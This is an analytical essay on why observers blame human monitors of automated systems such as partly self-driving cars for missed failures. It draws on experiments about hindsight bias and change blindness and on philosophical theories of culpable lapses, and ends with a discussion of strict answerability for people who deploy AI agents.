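The provision on automation bias could even count against a monitor. A hospital that had trained its radiologists about the bias could tell a jury that it had done its part, and that the radiologist who accepted the AI's "normal" had been warned. But people who know about a bias can still be affected by it, just as some of the trained Volvo drivers crashed despite knowing their car's limits.

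## Why people blame misses that could hardly be avoided

Participants in the Delft experiment held an attentive driver highly responsible for failing to take over in time, although nothing they read suggested she was careless. There are at least six explanations for such judgements. They differ mainly in the blame they predict for misses that nobody could have avoided, kind (a), and for misses that result from a long watch, kind (b). Almost any theory can explain why people blame a monitor who chose to look away, kind (c).

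### The monitor accepted a duty

A monitor agrees to watch for failures, so when she misses one she has not done what she agreed to do. If that were enough for blame, people would blame all three kinds of miss equally, however hard the failure was to notice. Duty clearly has some effect on blame. Most comments in the Delft experiment concerned the driver's duties, and Copp and colleagues' participants blamed Kate less when her employer had told her the car needed no oversight.

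*Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (Buckwalter and Turri, 2015) tested whether failing to carry out a duty is enough by itself for people to blame someone. The 79 American participants read about Walter, who promises to collect Brown from the airport but has a serious car accident and physically cannot go. One group chose among four statements about whether Walter was obligated and whether he was able, and 85 per cent chose "obligated but unable". The other group chose among similar statements about blame, and 97 per cent chose the one in which Walter was unable and not blameworthy.

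People make the same allowance when the duty comes with a job. *Does ought imply can?* (Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa, 2017) describes a lifeguard alone on a remote beach with two drowning swimmers. She rescues one because they are too far apart for her to rescue both. A lifeguard's duty is at least as clear as a monitor's, yet 28 of 42 participants assigned her no blame.

Breaking a duty is therefore not enough to draw blame when everyone can see that the person could not have done more. But a monitor's inability to notice a failure usually isn't obvious, unlike Walter's injuries or the distance between the swimmers.

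Duty may also increase blame indirectly, through the training that comes with it. In the three experiments in *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation*, people rated someone with relevant knowledge as more of a cause of an outcome than someone without it, even when both had done the same thing. The knowledge made it easier to imagine ways the person could have prevented the outcome. Observers may likewise find it easier to imagine a trained test driver braking in time than a commuter doing so, even if the training didn't improve the test driver's attention in the second hour of a shift.

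### People overrate how well anyone can notice things

People often fail to notice large changes in what they are looking at, especially if the change happens while they glance away or during a cut in a film. Psychologists call this change blindness. In 2000, Levin and colleagues asked people to predict whether they would notice changes from earlier experiments. *Change blindness blindness* (Beck, Levin and Angelone, 2007) reports that people predicted they would notice the changes 83 per cent of the time, but only 11 per cent of participants in the earlier experiments had noticed them.

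Observers who are equally optimistic about monitors would think that any reasonable person would have noticed the failure in misses of kinds (a) and (b). They would therefore blame monitors too much for both. Accurate information about how often people notice such failures should make these observers more lenient.

Beck and colleagues also tested whether people understand how much it helps to know that a change is coming. They showed students a photograph of a room for two seconds, then a brief blank screen, then the same room with one object replaced. Some students knew that something would change, while others were searching for a pair of glasses and learned about the change only afterwards. Those searching for glasses missed more changes, particularly in cluttered rooms, but students asked to predict the results expected both groups to do equally well. When Beck and colleagues emphasised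 the difference between the two tasks, the predictions improved but were still wrong.

A juror watching a video of a crash is in a similar position to the students who knew about the change. She knows a pedestrian is about to appear, and she may not realise how much that helps her spot them.

Monitors can also miss changes in plain view. Beck and colleagues mention the 1992 crash of an Airbus near Strasbourg, which other researchers attribute to the pilot's failure to notice a changed signal on the flight computer directly in front of him. Still, the gap between 83 and 11 per cent probably exaggerates how badly people misjudge monitors, because a monitor knows to look out for failures and a van stopped in the road is more conspicuous than many of the changes in these experiments.

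A harder problem for the overconfidence explanation is that people blame monitors even when they recognise that the monitor's ability was poor. Overconfidence can explain why the Delft participants thought the attentive driver should have coped, but not why they were so hard on the distracted drivers, whom they considered unable to cope.

### Knowing how it ended

Vasquez took her longest look away from the road on her first lap, and nothing happened. If no one had died later that evening, probably nobody would have reviewed the video. Two biases can make people judge the same conduct more harshly after a death.

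*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to overrate how foreseeable an outcome was once it is known. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate the probability of four possible results. People who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34 per cent on average, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57 per cent. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, but they still overrated its probability.

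*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge the same conduct more harshly when it ends badly. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in five studies, published in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), in which students judged medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a surgeon went ahead with a heart operation known to kill 8 per cent of patients. Students rated the thinking behind such decisions as worse when the outcome was bad, even though they knew everything the decision-maker had known. When asked, they said that outcomes should not affect their ratings.

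After a crash, both biases would increase blame for all three kinds of miss. Hindsight should matter most for kinds (a) and (b), where the monitor's defence is that she could not have been expected to notice the failure. If no crash had followed, the same misses would attract little blame.

*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2023), by Markus Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń, reports ten experiments with 2,043 participants. People who read about a harmful outcome thought that harm had been more probable beforehand, so they judged the person more negligent and more culpable. Kneer and Skoczeń also tested three ways to reduce these effects, some of which looked very promising while others failed.

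Comparing cases also reduces the effect of outcomes on blame. In *No luck for moral luck* (2019), Kneer and Edouard Machery showed people a lucky and an unlucky version of the same conduct side by side, and the vast majority blamed both people equally. The outcome affected blame when each participant saw only one version. A jury also sees only one version, because people who monitor self-driving cars don't go on trial for looking away when no one is crossing the road.

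The outcome seems to affect punishment more than blame. When researchers varied both a driver's negligence and the harm she caused, negligence had a strong effect on blame and the outcome a fairly slight one. Most people assigned severe punishment only if the driver had been negligent and the outcome was bad. *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm* (2010) also raises doubts about whether people blame others because they think the harm was foreseeable. In that study, ratings of how much a person had contributed to the harm predicted blame, but ratings of foreseeability and control did not.

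Hindsight also cannot explain the differences within the driving experiments described earlier. Every participant in the Delft study knew that Robyn's car had crashed. Knowing this may have raised all the ratings, but it does not explain why they were higher for distracted drivers.

### Whether blame waits for ability

Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning nobody is obliged to do something she is unable to do. If most people disagreed, they might also blame a monitor without asking whether she could have noticed the failure.

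Chituc, Henne and colleagues (2016), in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, tested whether ordinary people accept the principle that "ought" implies "can". Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, describe the first experiment from that study. Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon at a place half an hour's drive away. In one version, he sets off on time and his car breaks down. In the other, he decides he doesn't want to go and stays at home until 11:45. In both versions, he cannot arrive by noon. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that, at 11:45, he ought to meet Brown at noon.

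When the car broke down, 68 per cent denied that he ought to, but 60 per cent said that he ought to when he had stayed at home on purpose. In a further experiment, answers about what a person ought to do were related to how much people blamed him, but not to whether they thought he could do it.

People therefore seem to think that a person has no obligation to do what he is unable to do through no fault of his own, but many think the obligation remains if he caused the inability himself. If they judge monitors the same way, they would blame a monitor for a miss of kind (c), because she made herself unable to notice, and blame her little or not at all for a miss of kind (a). For kind (b), blame would depend on whether the observer thinks she let her attention lapse or lost it through no fault of her own. This account fits the Delft results for distracted drivers well.

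Kurthy and colleagues defend the philosophers' principle and object mainly to Buckwalter and Turri's wording. "Obligated but unable" could simply summarise the story, in which Walter first has an obligation and then becomes unable to fulfil it. When they offered the same four options, 88 per cent of participants chose that one. When they instead asked participants to choose between Walter being obligated "even if" he was unable and not obligated "because" he was unable, only 5 per cent said he was obligated. They also point out that Adams behaves so oddly towards a friend that participants may have misread the story. Finally, they suggest that self-imposed inability may be an exception to the principle.

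Henne and colleagues anticipated the objection that people were confused, and they found the same results when they excluded anyone who said that the impossible action was possible. Both sides make a reasonable case about obligation, but their dispute has limited bearing on monitors because both found that people rarely blame someone for a physical inability that was not his fault.

People excuse mental inability less readily than physical inability. In another of Buckwalter and Turri's experiments, Walter failed to collect Brown because of either the car accident or clinical depression. Participants in the depression version read that he was "not psychologically able" to go, but only 32 per cent agreed that he was literally unable, compared with 100 per cent after the accident. Average agreement that he deserved blame was 4.5 out of 7 for depression and just under 2 for the accident. Buckwalter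 and Turri found a similar difference between a playground worker who could not clear up broken glass because of a panic attack and one whose legs were paralysed.

Some participants reinterpreted a physical inability as a mental one. Kurthy and colleagues described a man who suffers "full body paralysis" while a child is drowning. Several participants decided he was merely afraid, and one wrote that he "needs to overcome his fear and save the girl".

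A worn-down monitor has no visible injury, so observers may treat her lapse more like Walter's depression than like his accident. This would explain why people might excuse misses of kind (a) but blame those of kind (b). The evidence is only suggestive, because participants may have blamed Walter for not asking somebody else to collect Brown, which he might have been able to do despite his depression, whereas a monitor who has stopped noticing things may not realise she needs help.

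### Inattention as a choice or a sign of not caring

Observers may also think that a monitor who missed something can't have been trying. If so, they would probably blame her most for a miss of kind (c) and least for a miss of kind (a) when they know she was watching. For a miss of kind (b), their blame would probably depend on how much control they think she had over her attention.

In Murray and colleagues' story of the forgotten cake ingredients, people blamed Randy less when his thoughts were hard to control. Murray and colleagues think that observers use their own experience of controlling their thoughts to estimate how well someone else can. This would put a monitor at a disadvantage, because a juror who feels alert in the courtroom and has never spent two hours supervising a car that needed no help may overestimate how well she would have paid attention.

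According to Murray's *Supplementary data for "Mental control and attributions of blame"*, perceived control explained only 9 per cent of the variation in blame in the first study. Adding four more measures, including how familiar the situation was and how readily people took another's perspective, raised this to 20 per cent.

People may also treat a lapse as evidence about the monitor's character. In *The Catch-22 Of Forgetfulness*, Irving, Murray and colleagues describe a disagreement between theorists who think people blame bad character directly and those who think character only provides evidence about what was going on in someone's mind. Both views could apply to a monitor who is known to drift off. Her reputation suggests that she couldn't easily help it, which would excuse her, but observers may also blame her for being inattentive by character.

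How strongly a miss suggests that a monitor is careless depends on how hard the failure was to notice. Suppose half of all monitors are careful and miss 30 failures in every 100, while the other half are careless and miss 60. If a monitor misses a failure, the probability that she is careless rises from 50 per cent to 67. But if the failure was impossible to notice, every monitor would have missed it, and the probability would stay at 50. It is therefore reasonable to infer carelessness from a miss when the failure was easy to notice, but not when it was impossible to notice. An observer who doesn't know how hard the failure was to notice can't tell whether the inference is justified.

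The main evidence against this explanation is that some participants in the Delft experiment held the attentive driver highly responsible. They cannot have been responding only to signs that she didn't care. They also did not clearly distinguish daydreaming from using a screen.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) looks at how companies, regulators and journalists describe an accident, while the other explanations concern what goes on in an observer's mind. Elish compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology.

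One of her two main cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor system. The reactor shut itself down, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

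Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission criticised the plant's management and the design of its controls, but also wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor.

Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, and the automation handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. When the angle became extreme, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning started again whenever he correctly lowered the nose. Airbus had known that ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. American news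 reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion.

Elish traces this blame partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, and American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. So when the pilot and autopilot together fail, only the pilot can officially have malfunctioned.

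Companies can create the same arrangement with a sign-off rule. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions reports that Amazon requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes made by junior and mid-level colleagues. Such a rule may catch errors, but it also makes the approver responsible in advance for any that get through.

If Elish is right, people will blame the nearest human for all three kinds of miss as long as the machine appears to have worked as designed. Evidence of a fault in the machine should shift some of the blame away from that person.

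Elish's own counterexample supports the second prediction but is harder to reconcile with the first. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused six known overdoses. The machine indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians delivered more. Although the technicians were the nearest humans, the *New York Times* blamed a "computer mistake" in a headline. Elish suggests that they escaped blame partly because the accidents became public slowly, after months of investigation, and partly because they had no way of knowing that the machine had failed. Of the operators in her cases, the technicians were the ones whose misses came closest to kind (a), and also the ones the press did not blame.

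In Elish's two main cases, alarms were sounding and the operators misunderstood what was wrong, rather than overlooking a silent failure. She also chose her cases to illustrate the concept of a moral crumple zone, so they can't show how often it applies. She does not claim that every automated system has one.

Experiments support only part of Elish's account. In Awad and Levine's first study, participants did not shift the machine's blame onto the monitor. Nguyen and colleagues cite Hans's finding that jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals. They also cite Lima and colleagues, whose respondents expected an AI system's developers to pay more for harm than its users. These findings do not contradict Elish's account of early news coverage, because jurors spend weeks hearing about a company that a headline may not mention.

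### What would separate the explanations

The table shows how much blame each explanation predicts after a crash.

| Explanation | Nobody could notice (a) | Worn down by watching (b) | Looked away (c) | What should reduce blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted duty | High | High | High | Learning that she had no duty to watch |
| Overrated noticing | High | High | High | Learning how often people notice |
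| Hindsight and outcome | High | High | High | Judging the conduct before knowing the outcome |
| Duty outlasting ability | Low | Depends on whose fault the inability was | High | Learning that the inability was not her fault |
| Inattention as choice | Low if she was clearly watching | Depends on her perceived control | High | Evidence that she was trying |
| Nearest human | High | High | High | Evidence of a fault in the machine or its design |

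None of the experiments described so far varied only whether a monitor could have noticed the failure. A new experiment could do so by changing a single sentence in a story. Every participant would read that a driver had supervised her car for two hours and was watching the road when the car failed to brake for an unlit van, and that someone in the van died. The sentence that changed would report how other drivers performed when researchers tested them in the same situation.

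| Version | Fresh drivers who braked in time | Drivers who braked in time after two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to notice | 95 in 100 | 95 in 100 |
| Kind (b) | 95 in 100 | 20 in 100 |
| Kind (a) | 0 in 100 | 0 in 100 |
| No figures | Not stated | Not stated |

Participants would rate how much they blamed the driver and the manufacturer, whether the driver cared about safety, and how well she could control her attention. They would also estimate how many drivers in her position would have braked in time.

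If people overestimate how easily others notice things, participants given no figures should blame the driver about as much as those told that the van was easy to notice, and both groups should blame her more than the groups given low figures do. If people accept only obvious inability as an excuse, blame should fall for kind (a) but much less for kind (b). If people see inattention as a choice, they should blame the driver according to how much control they think she had and how much they think she cared about safety.

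Equal blame in all four versions would support either the duty explanation or the moral crumple zone. Ratings of the manufacturer might help separate these, because the crumple zone implies that people will not blame the manufacturer even when no driver could have braked. People would show hindsight bias if they read that none of the 100 tested drivers had braked and still estimated that many could have. Outcome bias would raise blame in every version, so measuring it would need a second experiment in which the car narrowly misses the van.

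The brain-bleed experiment suggests that people respond to figures like these, although its error rates were for the AI rather than other radiologists. If blame ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points on a 100-point scale, the experiment would need about 140 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between any two versions.

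## When a monitor deserves blame for not noticing

People can have understandable reasons for blaming a monitor and still be wrong to blame her. Philosophers who ask when a lapse is culpable have mostly discussed everyday cases, such as forgotten errands and missed road signs. They disagree about what could make someone culpable for failing to notice something.

Three imaginary drivers show how these answers apply to monitors. Each has been supervising the same model of partly automated car for an hour when the car hits a stopped van and kills someone inside.

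- Dana is reading messages on her phone.
- Owen's eyes are on the road, but his mind has drifted to a problem at work, and he registers the van too late.
- Mira is watching closely. Her car begins to brake for the van as usual, then releases the brakes when it is too close for anyone to react.

Dana's miss is of kind (c) and Mira's is of kind (a). Owen's is of kind (b) if a fresh driver would have noticed the van in time.

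### Tracing a lapse to a knowing fault

Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that an unwitting failure is culpable only if it goes back to something the person did knowingly. Philosophers call this view volitionism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains it through John, who presses a button at a fitness centre, thinking it is a light switch. It starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. The argument has four steps:

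1. John did not know what he was doing, so he is culpable only if he is culpable for his ignorance.
2. People cannot choose their beliefs at will, so he is culpable for his ignorance only if he caused it by an earlier act, such as throwing away the instruction booklet unread.
3. That act must itself have been culpable. If he did not realise that he ought to read the booklet, he was ignorant then too, and the search moves further back.
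4. It can end only at something he did while consciously believing that it was wrong, all things considered.

On this view, Mira is blameless. Owen is too, unless he knowingly did wrong earlier, perhaps by setting out after a sleepless night even though he believed he shouldn't.

If Dana thought "I shouldn't be doing this" as she picked up the phone, she is culpable. But if she sincerely believed that a quick look was harmless while the car was driving itself, she is culpable only if that belief came from an earlier act or omission that she knew was wrong. An overconfident driver could therefore be less culpable than a nervous one who did the same thing.

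Critics object that volitionists excuse far too many people, because anyone could escape blame by never thinking about whether their conduct was wrong. Volitionists accept that much everyday blame is mistaken. Rosen replies that it is unfair to blame someone who, through no fault of their own, sees no compelling moral reason to act differently.

We have good reason to distrust everyday judgements about monitors, because observers overestimate what people notice and let the outcome influence them. But those errors concern whether a monitor could have noticed, so they give us no reason to excuse Dana, who could have seen the van by looking up.

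Some philosophers still look for an earlier fault but require less for something to count as one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless think it can be enough that a person was aware of doing something that risked a lapse of memory. By similar reasoning, Owen might deserve blame if he had noticed on earlier trips that he drifted off after forty minutes and still didn't take a break.

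On this view, teaching drivers about the vigilance decrement would make more of them culpable, because they would then be taking a known risk. Yet everyone who supervises a car for an hour takes that risk, and manufacturers sell the cars for this use. It is hard to say what Owen did wrong if he only used the car as intended.

### The capacity and a fair chance to notice

Other philosophers think a person can be culpable for a lapse without any earlier fault, provided she had the capacity to notice and a fair chance to use it. In *Accounting for Failure*, Clarke gives the example of Ann, who is driving an unfamiliar route. She is sober, within the speed limit and watching the road, but she is also thinking about work and has just solved a problem that had bothered her for days. She misses a stop sign and kills a passenger in another car.

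Clarke considers Ann blameworthy although she cares about driving safely. She was able to notice the sign, and nothing prevented her from using that ability. The passenger also had a claim not to be harmed in this way, so Ann wronged him even though she meant well.

Ann and Owen were in almost the same state of mind, but she was driving and he had been supervising for an hour. Clarke accepts that fatigue, sleep, illness or interference can temporarily block a capacity, and that this at least partly excuses a failure. How culpable Owen is therefore depends on whether an hour of uneventful supervision is an impediment of this kind. The monitoring experiments suggest that it can be, although it usually reduces the capacity to notice without removing it.

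Murray and Vargas, in *Vigilance and Control*, call the relevant capacity vigilance, meaning the ability to bring important considerations to mind when they matter. This is broader than the psychologists' sense of watching for signals. They compare two people who walk past a shop. Randy, who forgot the cake ingredients in the experiments by Murray and colleagues, here forgets the bourbon he promised a friend. Faye badly needs money but doesn't know that she would win a large cash prize as the shop's millionth customer. Randy is culpable because he had the information and failed to use it, but Faye had no way of knowing about the prize, and Mira is in the same position as Faye.

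Murray and Vargas also say that a demand for vigilance is unreasonable when the circumstances contain "systematic, competence-defeating features". One of their examples is a good navigator who has been misled about which city he is in. Long supervision is a less dramatic obstacle, but it is still systematic because it affects most people who do it. They also give more weight to how reliably people perform than to how reliable people think they are, so Owen's confidence that he could stay alert would not make it reasonable to expect him to.

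Under William FitzPatrick's further condition, ignorance is culpable when a person could reasonably have been expected to avoid it but failed to because of a vice such as overconfidence, laziness or self-indulgence. Dana probably meets this condition, but Owen does not unless a vice explains his lapse, such as being too arrogant to heed the car's advice to take a break.

Neil Levy objects that noticing is something that happens to people. If a person can't control whether his capacity to notice works on a given occasion, it works by chance, and nobody can reasonably expect him to notice. Murray and Vargas would answer that the brain's system for managing attention is part of what it means for a person to be in control, so it makes no sense to ask whether he also controls that system.

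Their answer works well for ordinary lapses like Randy's. It is less convincing for a monitor whose ability has declined during the watch, because he may no longer have had the capacity he failed to use. The philosopher George Sher says that a person could have noticed something if he would have noticed it in an appropriate range of similar situations, but it is hard to decide which situations belong in that range.

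Suppose drivers like Owen notice a stopped van 95 times in 100 during their first ten minutes of monitoring and 40 times in 100 after an hour. It is fairer to judge Owen's capacity to notice the van by the later rate, because monitoring had already worn down his attention. In situations like his, he would have failed more often than not, even though he clearly had the capacity in his first ten minutes.

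### What a lapse shows about caring

Angela Smith argues that a lapse can be blameworthy because of what it reveals about a person's attitudes. Forgetting a close friend's birthday may show that you care too little about the friend, even if you never decided to forget. Theories of this kind base blame on "quality of will", or how much regard a person has for others. Most of their defenders excuse factual ignorance more readily than Smith does, and think that an action can express disregard only if the person knows what they are doing.

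Dana's choice to read messages suggests that they mattered more to her than the people on the road. Owen's mind wandered after an hour, which is much weaker evidence that he didn't care, because urging Mackworth's watchers to try harder made no difference. Mira's miss shows nothing bad about her attitudes.

The main problem for this view is that some people who care a great deal still seem blameworthy. Sher describes Alessandra, who leaves her dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. A dispute there keeps her for several hours, she forgets the dog, and it collapses from the heat. She is fond of the dog, just as parents who forget a baby in a hot car usually love the baby.

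Levy and Matthew Talbert reply that people see a terrible outcome and wrongly infer that the person didn't care. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an experiment by Murray and colleagues in which judgements about forgetting depended mainly on whether the person had an adequate opportunity to remember. If so, most of the blame does not come from wrongly inferring that the person didn't care.

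Sher thinks Alessandra is culpable because her lapse fell below a standard she could have met and came from her own psychology. Her concern for her children and her anxiety about conflict made her forget the dog. Neither trait is a moral fault, but both are part of who she is. By this reasoning, Owen would be culpable if he could have stayed attentive and his attention drifted because he was absorbed in his work.

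Smith objects that causing a lapse is not enough to make someone blameworthy for it. Sher answers that the traits that caused Alessandra's lapse also make her a responsible agent, so people who blame her are responding to the whole person. Owen's case raises a further problem because the monotony of supervising helped cause his lapse, and it would probably have had a similar effect on someone with a quite different character.

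### Performance mistakes

Santiago Amaya and John Doris question whether a blameworthy person must have some moral defect, and conclude that people can be blameworthy without bad will. They discuss what they call performance mistakes, in which someone competent and well-meaning fails to do what she intended. For example, a parent who means to take a baby to nursery follows the usual route to work instead. Such mistakes sometimes break moral rules, and it often seems reasonable to hold people responsible for them, even though neither bad character nor an excuse explains what happened.

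*Two Dimensions of Responsibility* argues that blame responds to how well people carry out their intentions as well as to the intentions themselves, because living and working together requires people to perform adequately. This might explain why people care when a monitor fails to notice an automation failure.

In *Negligence*, Amaya distinguishes negligence from recklessness and from excusable ignorance. Annie cooks with peanut oil for a friend who is allergic to peanuts. If she remembers the allergy but takes the risk because lunch is late, she is reckless. If her roommate has refilled the olive oil bottle with peanut oil and she has no reason to suspect it, her ignorance excuses her. If she forgets the allergy, she is negligent. Dana, if she knew the danger, resembles the reckless Annie, and Mira resembles the Annie who didn't know the bottle held peanut oil.

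Owen most resembles the Annie who forgets, and Amaya and Doris give a good reason not to excuse him merely because he meant well. But a performance mistake is one made by someone who was competent at the time. Owen's task may have impaired his ability to do it, whereas Annie's cooking did not impair her memory of the allergy.

| Basis for blame | Dana, on her phone | Owen, mind wandering | Mira, watching closely |
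|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier knowing fault | Culpable if she believed it was wrong | Blameless unless he knowingly did wrong earlier | Blameless |
| Capacity and a fair chance | Culpable | Depends on how far the hour had reduced his capacity | Blameless |
| What the lapse shows about caring | Culpable if it shows too little regard for others | Usually blameless | Blameless |
| Origin in the person's psychology (Sher) | Culpable | Culpable if he could have stayed attentive | Blameless |

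Mira is not blameworthy on any of the four accounts, so none of them supports an observer who blames her for a miss of kind (a). The accounts differ most on Owen. An account based on capacity is the most plausible for him, because it can explain both why Ann is blameworthy and why a worn-down monitor might not be. But the capacity that matters has to be the one he has after an hour on watch.

Blame may also be a matter of degree. If most drivers still notice the van after an hour, Owen has only a partial excuse. He might owe the victim's family an apology and feel guilty without deserving prison. Clarke cites Gary Watson, who thinks parents who forget a child in a car should not be criminally punished but still have something to be forgiven for.

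In *Situational Dependence and Blame's Arrow*, Isserow (2024) argues that people are bad at detecting circumstances that partly excuse others, and so regularly fail to blame as they should. An uneventful hour of monitoring is an especially easy circumstance to overlook.

### What happens to the blame a monitor sheds

Owen may be blameless without anyone else being to blame. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci use the term "culpability gap" for cases in which an automated system contributes to a harm and nobody can justifiably be blamed for it. Beckers and colleagues used the same term for cases in which the public blames a driver more than the driver's ability warrants. The two can occur together, because people who want someone to blame may choose a monitor who doesn't deserve it.

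A monitor and her employer must each meet the conditions for blame separately. Their culpability does not have to add up to 100 per cent, as a jury's shares of fault do, so excusing the monitor does not automatically make her employer more culpable, and blaming her employer does not make her less so.

Suppose Dana, Owen and Mira are test operators whose managers make them work long shifts alone and do not check on them. The managers had months to plan the job, rather than seconds to react, and could read decades of research on monitoring. By the standard of capacity and a fair chance, the managers are easier to blame than Owen. If he is excused, they may be the only ones at fault. If they could have foreseen that lone operators would use their phones, they share the fault for Dana's crash, but she is still fully to blame for using hers.

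Perhaps nobody is culpable for Mira's crash if the brake failure was new and the company had tested the car carefully. A responsibility gap can also arise when a company ought to have known better but the knowledge was spread among its employees. The engineer who understood the limits of attention may have had no say over shifts, and the manager who set the shifts may never have heard of those limits. A volitionist would find it particularly hard to blame anyone here, because no single person knowingly did wrong. The company as an organisation could still have been expected to bring the engineer and the manager together.

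A person can be required to answer for a harm without being to blame for it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue for what they call strict moral answerability in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. On this view, a person who deploys an AI agent has to answer for what it does, regardless of fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. In their example, the head of a research group uses an agent to handle dozens of emails an hour. She can't check each one without losing the agent's benefit, so she should set its rules in advance, decide when it must consult her, and revise the rules after seeing what it did.

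This places responsibility at the stage when people can still exercise it well. Baum and colleagues note that monitoring is the hardest part of supervision to sustain. Their argument does not apply to an employee whose only job is to approve the agent's actions, because her employer chose the agent and its rules and so had most of the earlier opportunity to take precautions.

### The case for a strict standard

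Deterrence is one serious argument for holding monitors to account even when their attention faded through no fault of their own. Nobody can see whether Owen's attention faded or he wasn't trying, so if courts accept fading attention as an excuse, careless monitors will claim it too. A strict rule removes that excuse and gives every monitor a reason to sleep properly, put the phone away and take breaks.

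A penalty can influence a monitor's choices, such as whether to use a phone on duty, but it can't give people an ability they lack. Suppose 1,000 monitors each face a failure after two hours and 300 miss it, 100 because they were on their phones and 200 because their attention had faded. If the threat of prison halved phone use, it would prevent at most 50 misses. A harsher sentence might prevent more of the phone cases, but it would prevent the other misses only if it led monitors to rest or stop sooner, which their employer might not allow. Punishing phone use whether or not anyone is hurt would target that choice more directly.

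A second argument for blame is that monitors accept the duty to watch. Test operators are paid to do it, and other people rely on them. Murray and Vargas point out that a person who accepts criticism for a mistake signals that she considers herself competent and can be trusted with the role. A monitor who wants that trust therefore has to accept criticism for some lapses.

How much a monitor's acceptance of the role counts toward blaming her depends on what she knew when she accepted it. An operator who understood that her attention would fade, and who could stop to rest, has accepted more responsibility than a commuter who read that she must "remain attentive". But agreeing to do something impossible doesn't make either of them able to do it. If the role requires more than people can do, the monitor's acceptance is a reason to question both her and the employer who offered her the role.

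The strongest argument concerns third parties. The people in the van never agreed to take part in a test or to share the road with a tired monitor. Their injuries are just as bad even if the monitor has a good excuse, and it would be unfair to leave them to bear the consequences.

Victims have a strong claim to compensation, an explanation and measures to prevent another crash. The law can make a company or its insurer pay without finding anyone culpable, and the company can usually do more than the monitor to prevent another crash. Criminal punishment is harder to justify by the victims' losses, because it expresses condemnation and those losses do not show that the monitor deserves it. Arizona's "gross deviation" test already spares people from criminal punishment for ordinary lapses.

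A strict standard is therefore most defensible for things monitors can control, such as using a phone, drinking, or continuing to monitor after they notice they are drifting off. It is hardest to defend when it requires them to notice something that people in their position usually miss.
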